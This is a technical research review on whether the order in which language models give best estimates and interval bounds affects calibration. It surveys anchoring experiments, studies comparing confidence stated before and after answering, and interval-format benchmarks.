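Claude Opus 4.5 appears in two of these benchmarks. Its coverage was 42.6% when Hobor and colleagues asked for the best estimate first, and up to 72.6% in QuantSightBench, which asked for the lower bound first. This gap is not strong evidence for starting with a bound, because other differences between the benchmarks could have produced it. Hobor and colleagues asked for obscure population statistics at the 95% level, while QuantSightBench asked for forecasts at the 90% level and supplied background information.

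Differences between benchmarks other than question order can greatly affect coverage. Hobor and colleagues and Koyun both appear to have asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a best estimate first, but its coverage was 9.5% on population statistics and around 60% on clinical trials. With a gap of about 50 points, an order effect would be very hard to detect by comparing benchmarks, even if it were as large as the ten-point gain that Block and Harper found when people wrote down an estimate first.

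GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% for 90% intervals in QuantSightBench and 65.3% for 80% intervals in Vivalt's study of economics experiments. Dividing coverage by the nominal level gives 0.83 and 0.82, so GPT-5.1 fell short by about the same proportion in both, and its lower coverage in Vivalt's study doesn't by itself suggest worse calibration. Claude Opus 4.5's results still differ widely after the same adjustment, with ratios of 0.45 in QuantSightBench and 0.81 in Vivalt's study.

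Adjusting statistically for every difference at once would require many benchmarks whose question order varied independently of their other features. The table has only seven, and none of them clearly puts both bounds before the best estimate, so no adjustment can estimate the effect of that order.

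## Anchoring experiments on language models

The anchoring argument for asking for bounds before a best estimate assumes that the estimate, once written, would influence the bounds that follow and bring them closer together. Many experiments show that a number in the prompt can shift a model's estimate, though the effect ranges from almost nothing to near-total copying. There is much less evidence on whether anchors bring bounds closer together, because researchers have mostly measured how far an anchor moves the estimate, not how it changes the range around it.

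### Anchors supplied in the prompt

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of these they followed the standard procedure from psychology. The model first said whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway was higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimated the number. Each question had a high anchor and a low anchor, and most models answered it 100 times with each. Huang and colleagues then calculated an anchoring index:

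index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' averages ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Because the formula takes the absolute value, random differences between the medians always count as anchoring, so the lowest averages are probably slightly too high.

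For the other 40 questions, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine, before asking for something like the weight of a pelican. These numbers had less effect. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 13% of these questions, compared with 37% of the higher-or-lower questions. Across both sets, the share of questions with clear anchoring ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

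All of these models are well behind today's best. Jhang tested newer ones in autumn 2026, using anchors of 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to a random number generator and others to a reliable source. When the anchor was described as random, the small Qwen3-8B gave estimates that were on average about 2.15 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one. The anchors differed by a factor of 2.25, so the model was nearly copying them. The ratio was only about 1.03 for gpt-oss-120b, and anchors described as random also had little effect on GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

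Jhang names AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026) as the closest earlier work. AnchorBench also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and covers several ways a number can enter a prompt.

Stronger models may resist anchors because they know more of the answers. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 and two Gemini Flash configurations after a trial run showed that they already knew too many of the answers. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly zero on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, which it couldn't have known.

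The second result may not be a bias. When a model has to estimate an invented quantity and the prompt contains one number, that number is the only evidence available, and using it may be reasonable. This defence doesn't apply to a model's own best estimate, which provides no new evidence, so if writing the estimate down makes the model more certain, the added certainty is unsupported.

Confidence seems to affect anchoring separately from accuracy. According to a summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that a model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong but remains susceptible when its confidence is low, even if it is accurate. If a model's own earlier estimates act as anchors in the same way, question order should matter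 most where the model is least sure, which is also where it needs wide intervals. A test that used mostly familiar facts could easily miss the effect.

How strong anchoring appears also depends on how researchers test for it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes an anchoring test with 2,430 variants, designed to show how such choices can lead to different conclusions. The variants combine nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, questions, rules for outliers and ways of introducing the anchor.

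### Whether reasoning and other remedies help

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions with clear anchoring:

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supplying background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Giving the model a second turn to refine its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
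| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting the final layer with an early one (two versions) | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
| Having the model set a standard, then answer by it | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The last remedy, which makes the model reason before it answers, gave the largest improvement, but only for Llama. For Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions from 43% to 35% but increased it on the questions with irrelevant numbers from 35% to 50%. Each figure is based on 100 questions or fewer, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

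Models trained to reason showed anchoring slightly less often than the others. Qwen3-235B showed clear anchoring on 22% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. These gaps amount to a few questions, and the models differ in much more than reasoning. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would be a better test. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces mentioned the anchor more often on questions where it was anchored. This doesn't show that mentioning the anchor caused the anchoring, since a model with little information about a quantity has less other material to include in its reasoning.

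Anchoring also appears in longer exchanges. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices and instructed the sellers to use anchoring. Anchoring influenced the models much as it does people. In a review of earlier work, Jhang notes that reasoning models were less anchored in these negotiations, but that some stronger GPT models stayed anchored when told to reason step by step or to ignore the hint. Reasoning seems to weaken anchoring in some settings, but not to remove it reliably.

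### Where anchoring arises inside the network

Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that carry the effect of an anchor. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the correct answer and two anchors. Before each question, a sentence about a slot machine mentioned one of the anchors, and a control version replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length. The average answer moved towards the anchor in all four models tested (7 or 8 billion parameters each), by 2% to 20% of the range of the options.

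To find the pathways responsible, Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between the network's components by how much they seemed to contribute to the effect. They then ran the control prompt and replaced the activity on all but the highest-ranked connections with activity from the anchored run. If the model still behaved as though it had seen no anchor, the highest-ranked connections must carry most of the effect. The best ranking method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where a score near 1 means that small sets of connections recover nearly all of the difference between the two runs.

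High and low anchors worked through largely the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for one were also in the top 5% for the other, and connections chosen for one worked almost as well for the other. This matters for intervals because a best estimate is a low anchor for the upper bound and a high anchor for the lower bound. To narrow the interval, it would have to pull the upper bound down and the lower bound up, and the overlap suggests that a single mechanism could do both.

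The location of these pathways varies between model families. Huang and colleagues found that anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B acted mainly before the middle layers. Owusu and colleagues also found it fairly early in two Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of two Qwen models. Further training also changes which connections matter most. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the difference, but the same number chosen from the ranking for its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. An internal correction developed for one model may therefore fail on a closely related one.

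### A model's own earlier answer

In most of these experiments, the researcher supplies the anchor, but question order concerns a self-generated anchor, a number the model itself wrote. The closest experiment uses yes-or-no answers instead of numbers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open-weight models pairs of questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong filled in the model's answer to the first question, as "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another, and measured how likely the model was to answer "Yes" to the second. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer.

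Changing the first answer moved the probability that the second answer would be "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the very small Qwen3-0.6B. A model's earlier answer can thus affect a later one even without an instruction to be consistent.

But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" *less* likely for more than half of the pairs. Some of these decreases make sense, since someone who calls chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "Yes" made a second one more likely for 12% of the pairs when Armstrong told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% when the prompt cast it as a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so their logical relationships can't explain the difference. A written best estimate might likewise affect the bounds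 differently under different system prompts, so a test of order should include more than one system prompt.

Armstrong also found that, in each model, the influence depended on a single direction in its internal activity, which was the same across topics. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the influence in any model. But the direction represents the difference between yes and no, and a written number may not affect a model's internal activity in a similar way.

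#### What yes-or-no answers can't show

The average of a yes-or-no answer determines its spread. If the probability of "Yes" is p, the variance is p(1 − p), so raising p from 50% to 70% lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.21. The centre and spread of a numerical answer can change independently. For question order, the change that matters is the spread shrinking around a fixed centre, which a yes-or-no design cannot detect.

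Reducing an answer to two options can reverse the direction of anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine options, a low anchor lowered its average answer by 14% of the range, and a high anchor raised it by 20%. With two options, the low anchor raised the average by 11% and the high anchor lowered it by 42%. Armstrong's many negative effects are therefore poor evidence that a best estimate would push the bounds away from it.

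Another difficulty is that Armstrong inserted the first answers. When the instruction-tuned models were asked the second questions alone, they gave one of the two answers with at least 99% probability on about two thirds of them. Each question appeared equally often first and second, so about two thirds of the comparisons must have included a first answer that the model would almost never have given. A model may respond to the next question differently after such an answer than after one it would have given itself.

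#### Self-generated numbers

One remedy Huang and colleagues tested was a second turn in which the model refined its answer, with its first estimate still in the conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average anchoring index on higher-or-lower questions from 0.46 to 0.56. The model may have stayed close to its first estimate, which was already anchored, but the original anchor was also still in the conversation, so we can't separate the two influences.

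By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" seemed to have almost no effect on its numerical estimate. Huang and colleagues traced which tokens influenced the estimate and found that the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question mattered. They traced only six questions of this type.

Jhang came closest to testing the order of numbers. Models gave five weighted estimates of a probability, and in some conditions they wrote a single point estimate first. In a pilot on four word problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 19.3 percentage points when it listed the five estimates freely and 7.3 when it wrote a point estimate first and then listed the five in ascending order. A larger preregistered experiment with four other models tested these two changes separately. On similar word problems, writing the point estimate first changed the average error by −0.2 points,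 with an interval from −1.6 to 1.4.

This is good evidence that writing a point estimate first has little effect on accuracy in such problems, at least on average over the four models. It doesn't show whether the five estimates moved closer together. If the models anchored strongly on the point estimate, the higher estimates would fall and the lower ones would rise, so their average could stay almost the same.

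### Why a shifted estimate says little about width

Suppose a model's answers to a question average 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and an anchor then has an influence of one fifth. The anchor could act in at least two ways. The model might repeat the anchor in one reply out of five and otherwise answer as before, or it might move every answer a fifth of the way towards the anchor. The results are as follows:

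| Anchor | How it acts | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 20 |
| 200 | The model repeats it in one reply out of five | 120 | 44 |
| 200 | Every answer moves a fifth of the way | 120 | 16 |
| 100 | The model repeats it in one reply out of five | 100 | 18 |
| 100 | Every answer moves a fifth of the way | 100 | 16 |

With an anchor of 200, the average rises by 20 in both cases, but the spread more than doubles in one and shrinks by a fifth in the other. Reporting only the average would not distinguish the two cases. An anchor of 100, typically where a model's own best estimate would lie, leaves the average unchanged and narrows the spread in both cases. Standard anchoring measures would therefore show no effect in the situation that question order creates.

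None of these anchoring experiments measured how an anchor changes both a model's central estimate and the interval it states, but several collected data relevant to the spread of the model's answers. For irrelevant numbers, Huang and colleagues measured the average relative difference between answers with and without the anchor. That difference can grow because the average answer shifts or because answers become more variable, so it mixes the two effects. Owusu and colleagues calculated the total variation distance, which measures how much probability moved between the options but not whether the distribution widened. In an unplanned analysis, Jhang examined the spread of the five estimates, but related it to the size of the anchoring effect instead of testing whether anchors changed it.

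*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) provides the most useful data. It reports the probability that each of six small, old models gave to every whole percentage from 0% to 100%. The prompts mentioned either 10 or 65, then asked for a quantity such as the share of United Nations members that belong to the European Union. The higher anchor typically raised the expected answer by about 7 percentage points, or 13% of the distance between the anchors. On a similar question with the same anchors, Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved by 20 points. For the largest model, Llama-2-7B, the higher anchor sometimes lowered the expected answer.

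Valencia-Clavijo summarizes these distributions by their expected values, but the same probabilities determine their standard deviations. The code and processed data are public, so a researcher could check without a new experiment whether the anchors narrowed or widened the distributions. Anchors of 10 and 65 may be far from what a model would answer without an anchor, so a fuller test would add one at the model's expected unanchored answer. It would also need to have the model state interval bounds, because a model whose answers cluster more tightly after an anchor won't necessarily state a narrower interval.

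## Experiments on stating confidence before or after the answer

Researchers have directly tested whether a language model's confidence is better calibrated when the model states it before or after its answer. Confidence stated afterwards has usually been slightly better calibrated, but one set of experiments found large improvements when the model stated its confidence without answering. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions and prompts rather than the order.

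### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

Confidence stated before the answer can only refer to the question, while confidence stated afterwards refers to the particular answer given. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the first kind as the model's probability of answering correctly given its current abilities. If a model gets a question right on six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 60% every time. Its confidence afterwards should be higher on the six right attempts than on the four wrong ones, provided the model can tell them apart.

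In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) write the probability that the model is right as P(c = 1 | x) before it answers and P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ) afterwards. Here x is the question, z is the model's reasoning, ŷ is its answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over the answers the model might give, the second probability must equal the first. For example, a model with a 60% chance of solving a question might afterwards be 90% confident in half of its answers and 30% in the other half.

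The usual measure of calibration here is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size. In the example, ECE can be zero both before and after the answer, even though the confidence figures given after the answer are more useful. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and c, improves from 0.24 to 0.15.

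A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence also has an ECE of zero, much as a forecaster can reach 90% coverage with uninformative intervals. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

### The same models before and after answering

In July 2026, Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two orders in seven models. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem without attempting it, then received the problem again and solved it, and finally estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The problems came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and maths. The table shows ECE in percentage points, before and after answering:

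| Model | Factual recall | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20 → 19 | 38 → 29 | 38 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 → 8 | 34 → 27 | 19 → 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 → 23 | 41 → 39 | 34 → 31 |
| Qwen3-7B | 32 → 32 | 38 → 35 | 41 → 37 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 47 → 31 | 37 → 33 | 27 → 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32 → 29 | 39 → 35 | 32 → 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 → 22 | 35 → 33 | 31 → 27 |

In 19 of the 21 comparisons, ECE was lower when models stated their confidence after answering. The average reduction across all 21 was about 4.5 points. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. AUROC also improved in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The largest gain was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths, from 0.50 to 0.79. Kale's explanation is that working through a maths problem reveals information about the answer's reliability that the question alone doesn't.

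The choice of test questions may have favoured confidence stated after the answer. Kale selected them so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Suppose a model is 95% confident before answering and is right 95% of the time. If a researcher then selects questions so that only 65% of the answers are right, the same 95% confidence looks 30 points too high. This selection affects confidence stated afterwards less, because that confidence can be lower on the wrong answers.

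The two requests also differed in wording. The earlier prompt told the model to think briefly about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and possible failure modes, while the later one only asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Some of the 4.5 points could therefore come from the wording.

### Models trained to state their confidence

Training can greatly improve the calibration of confidence stated before the answer. Li and colleagues had several Qwen2.5 models state their confidence before each answer, and rewarded them when it was close to the share of right answers over several attempts at the same question. In the 3-billion-parameter model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 54 to 9 points on maths and from 66 to 14 on factual questions, although the training used only maths problems. Poor calibration in a model without this training therefore doesn't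 show that a question contains too little information for a good estimate.

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state confidence both before and after the answer in one reply. The reward depended on how closely the first figure matched the model's success rate over several attempts and how closely the second matched whether that answer was right. On maths problems like those in training, the second figure had an ECE of 2.8 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. The best methods that gave only one figure had ECEs of 5.9 and 2.3 points, respectively.

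These results don't compare the two positions, because they include only the second of the two figures. Two of the simpler methods in the same experiment give a more direct comparison. Both trained the model to match its success rate over several attempts, but one put the confidence before the reasoning and the other put it after the answer:

| Model and test | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
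|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 7B, GPQA (expert science) | 38.7 | 21.8 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 7B, TriviaQA (trivia) | 13.0 | 12.1 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 7B, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 66.1 | 46.4 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 30B, maths | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 30B, GPQA | 19.0 | 9.0 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 18.3 | 18.3 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 75.6 | 49.2 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

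In every test, confidence stated after the answer was better at separating right answers from wrong ones than confidence stated before it. It was also better calibrated on expert science and obscure facts. On maths, confidence stated before the answer had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE), but for the larger model it was hardly better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

The training method may have made the confidence figure stated before the answer worse than it had to be. Li and colleagues apply the reward for confidence only to the words that state it and the reward for accuracy only to the answer, but this experiment used a simplified version of their method that combines the rewards. Finlay and colleagues found that combining rewards from the start in their own method made the figure stated before the answer collapse to a handful of values.

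When the smaller model stated its confidence both before and after answering, the second figure differed little from the first. On questions unlike those in training, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, but they may be small partly because the first figure was still in the context and could anchor the second.

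Swapping the two training targets raised both models' ECE on all three tests outside the training subject, which supports the idea that the figures estimate different things. The larger model's ECE on expert science rose from 2.5 to 14.3 points, but the smaller model's ECE on maths barely changed.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found much larger benefits from asking for confidence separately from the answer. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, a model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It answers the same questions in a separate conversation. They tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice science questions and compared the method with several others, including one where the model stated its confidence in each answer and one where it answered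 all ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

The following figures are averages of the ECE for each subject, in percentage points. The first group is expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, and the second is school and college biology, where the models got about 80% to 95% of questions right.

| Questions | Model | Confidence in each answer | Count after answering | Count without answering |
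|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert science | Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Expert science | Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.1 | 50.2 | 16.1 |
| Expert science | GPT-4o | 37.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 |
| Easier biology | Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Easier biology | Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.3 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| Easier biology | GPT-4o | 3.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because the model estimates a count out of ten in both. Leaving out the answers reduced ECE by 12 to 34 points on the expert questions. On the easier ones it made no difference for GPT-4o and increased ECE for the other two models, which became underconfident. Across all nine subjects, ECE fell from 24.7 to 14.5 points for Llama 3, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The published averages for Claude 3 and GPT-4o appear to be the wrong way round, so these come from the scores for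 each subject.)

The method also lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 100 obscure factual questions. Its overall confidence was 78% when it had just answered the questions and 25% when it hadn't, while its accuracy was 36% in both cases. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free method, but ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here. That gap is still far smaller than the 42-point gap after answering.

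Results for coding agents are more mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether another agent running the same model would complete each of 100 software tasks. Some agents saw only the task and the existing code, while others also saw the finished patch. AUROC was 0.02 to 0.09 higher without the patch for all three models tested, but none of these differences was significant. ECE was lower without the patch for GPT-5.2-Codex (35 points, versus 42 with it), higher for Gemini 3 Pro (77 versus 66) and nearly the same for Claude Opus 4.5 (38 versus 37).

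An ideal forecaster could ignore the patch, so seeing it shouldn't make predictions worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch anchors the agent. Telling agents to look for bugs before giving a probability reduced the ECE of estimates made after seeing the patch to 30, 53 and 24 points for the three models. Changing the instruction had a larger and more consistent effect than showing or hiding the patch.

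### Why the results seem to clash

Question difficulty explains much of the apparent conflict. The answer-free method generally lowered the models' confidence, which improves calibration when they are overconfident and worsens it when they aren't. The large gains came from questions the models often got wrong. The method would therefore look better on average in a test with mostly hard questions than in one with mostly easy questions.

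How much work a model does to answer also matters. Kale told models to solve each problem carefully, so a model judging its answer could use its working. In the separate conversation that measured accuracy, Xu and colleagues told models to give only the letter of their chosen option. If the models answered as briefly when they also estimated their score, answering would have given them little new evidence but still committed them to particular answers.

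The baselines also differed, as Kale used a new request to have models judge a finished answer, whereas Xu and colleagues asked for the answers and the confidence together. Both studies kept the earlier confidence figure separate from the answer, so neither measured how a figure already in the reply affects the rest of it. Finlay and colleagues put everything in one reply, but only after training the models to use that format.

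Details like these can matter as much as the effect under study. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and compared that confidence with the probability the model assigned to the words of the answer. When they changed only the text that preceded the answer in measuring this probability, the difference in ECE between the two measures shifted by 28.7 points on average, almost as much as the original difference of 30.4 points. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which measure was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the instruction and little from where the answer began. This result concerns word probabilities, but it is a reason to doubt that a gap of four or five points between two differently worded requests is due to order.

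### Confidence in the model's own answer

A model may also be more confident after answering because the answer is its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either as the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and the model then rated its confidence in that answer.

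Six open models reported higher confidence in the same answers when the answers appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points, respectively. When the open models stated percentages, their average difference was smaller on maths problems (10 points) and on questions about common misconceptions (8 points).

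Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this reduced ECE. But they asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and a calibrated model's confidence would have averaged 25% per option, or 100% in total. The models' totals averaged 198% to 315% for answers presented as their own and 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's, depending on how they expressed confidence. Because the models were so overconfident, almost anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced ECE. Presenting answers as the user's might reduce ECE less, or even increase it, on questions the model usually gets right.

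Many of the answers were also ones the model wouldn't have chosen, and the wording changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". The experiment still shows that attributing an answer to the model can raise its confidence without adding evidence. Kale's later prompt also referred to "your answer", yet calibration usually improved, so any such effect there was smaller than the benefit of asking later.

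### When a model forms its confidence

Experiments on a model's internal activity suggest that confidence in an answer forms just after the answer ends. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in short factual answers. The experiments looked for places in the text where changing the model's internal activity changed its later rating.

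The line break right after the answer was the most informative place to intervene. When the researchers replaced the model's activity there on a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence question, its confidence rating fell. Using activity from another high-confidence question had much less effect. Interventions at the line break worked best in earlier layers of the network, while interventions just before the model stated its rating worked best in later layers. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve that evaluation when it gives its rating.

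Interventions at the last position before the answer had no detectable effect on the rating. Confidence stated after the answer thus draws mainly on an evaluation that doesn't yet exist when a model states its confidence first. Models still have some useful information before they answer. Kale trained small predictors on the activity of the five open models, and their average AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.70 using activity from before the answer, compared with 0.67 to 0.76 using activity from after it.

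Piskorz and colleagues trained probes to estimate Llama-2-7B's uncertainty about a number before it wrote any digits. The probes' 90% intervals contained about 91% of the values the model generated when it continued the same series repeatedly. On real data from sources that the probes hadn't seen in training, the intervals contained 82%.

These intervals describe the range of numbers the model is likely to write, whether or not those numbers are close to the correct value. A model that almost always writes the same wrong number would therefore have a very narrow interval.

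### From confidence figures to intervals

The findings about confidence apply only partly to intervals. A confidence figure rates an answer that is already fixed, whereas with a 90% interval the probability is fixed and the model has to estimate bounds that match it. The closest match to a confidence figure is the confidence rating at the end of the four-step method.

A model also has a good reason to change its confidence after answering, but that reason doesn't apply to intervals. Before answering, the model must predict both which answer it will give and whether that answer will be right. An interval for the population of Montreal refers to the same population whether the best estimate comes before or after it. Writing "4.76 million" gives the model no new information about Montreal, although the reasoning that led to the figure might. A test of order should therefore allow the same reasoning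 before the response in both orders, or no reasoning in either. Otherwise a benefit of reasoning could look like a benefit of giving the best estimate first.

A model's preference for its own answers suggests the opposite, that its intervals will be too narrow after it gives a best estimate. Suppose a model is correctly 60% confident that the truth lies within 20 units of its estimate. Suppose also that attributing the estimate to the model raises its confidence to 78%, matching the 18-point average increase above. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation shrinks by about 31%. A 90% interval based on this narrower distribution would contain the truth only 74% of the time.

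The actual effect on intervals could be much smaller, since interval width poorly reflected how sure Hu and Simmons's football fans felt. A direct test would show the model the same best estimate, labeled as either its own or the user's, and then ask for the bounds.

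## Experiments that change how a model is asked for an interval

No published experiment appears to have asked language models for the same bounds and best estimate in both orders and compared coverage, though one may exist in a little-noticed appendix or forum post. Researchers have changed other parts of the request, such as the confidence level or the way the model expresses its uncertainty. A few of these experiments come close to testing the effect of order, and the rest show what a direct test would have to control.

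### Percentiles, standard deviations and lists of estimates

The closest comparison comes from *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 178 statistics about salaries, company finance and health. The researchers calculated each statistic by filtering a dataset on randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Probably nobody has published that figure, so a model has to estimate it.

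Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-4o to express their uncertainty in three formats. In the percentile format, the model gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles in that order, so it writes the lower bound of a 90% interval before its central estimate. In the mean-and-deviation format, it gives its central estimate first and then a standard deviation. In the default format, it chooses a type of probability distribution and gives its parameters. The format had no meaningful effect on accuracy or calibration.

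This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. The percentile and default prompts have the model discuss its numbers before the final answer. The default prompt even has the model state the range it expects before giving the parameters, so a bound could come first in any format. The formats also differ in more than order, since a model might misjudge the interval width that a standard deviation implies.

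The benchmark is also too small to rule out a modest effect. Suppose one format's intervals covered the truth and the other's missed it on 10% of all questions, and the reverse happened on 5%. With 178 questions, that five-point difference in coverage would have a standard error of about 2.9 points and wouldn't be statistically significant. Averaging over subjects could hide an effect too. The models were overconfident about finance and health but underconfident about salaries, so a format that widened every interval would have improved calibration on some questions and worsened it on others.

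In Jhang's pilot on four word problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote a point estimate before a list of five. The pilot also varied the order of the list. The average error was 7.3 percentage points with an ascending list and 6.3 with a descending one, but this difference means little with only four problems.

A larger experiment by Jhang shows why a test of order has to request the same numbers in every condition. Some prompts asked for five estimates, and others asked for five estimates with a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error on one set of problems by 2.75 points. Using a weighted average of the five estimates instead of a simple average changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Asking for weights had therefore changed the estimates themselves. Asking for a best estimate could change a model's bounds in the same way, wherever the best estimate appears.

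Changing the format can also move the central estimate, which a researcher who looks only at the spread of the estimates would miss. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models revised a probability after receiving new information. When they gave five weighted estimates instead of one number, the average revision in the expected direction was 43% and 68% smaller in two models run locally, and about 10% smaller in a third configuration.

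### Requesting different confidence levels

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, ran a much larger experiment on the requested confidence level. They collected nearly 7,000 questions with numerical answers from existing tests of finance, medicine and general knowledge. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, gave only a lower and an upper bound, at levels from 60% to 95%. Some prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was as follows:

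| Questions | 60% requested | 95% requested | 60%, step by step | 95%, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17.0% | 21.1% | 19.8% | 21.5% |
| Medicine | 60.4% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| General knowledge | 68.9% | 67.1% | 81.2% | 79.6% |

Coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level, so on general knowledge questions the intervals were much too narrow at 95% but slightly too wide at 60%. Bahaj and colleagues describe the models as overprecise in general, but on these questions this depends on the requested level.

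Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on general knowledge from 68.0% to 80.5%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.3%. If one prompt encouraged more reasoning than the other, an effect as large as GPT-4o-mini's could easily hide an effect of question order.

Bahaj and colleagues also report that interval width had almost no correlation with the requested level. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the level had no effect, because a few enormous answers can dominate the calculation. The largest of the 1,606 general-knowledge answers is half the sum of them all. If Bahaj and colleagues pooled all the questions and widths were roughly proportional to the answers, even a model that widened every interval by the right amount would have shown a correlation of only about 0.01. The reported correlations were between about −0.01 and 0.01. The flat coverage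 is better evidence that the requested level did not affect the intervals. A test of order should compare the widths of two intervals for the same question, preferably as a ratio.

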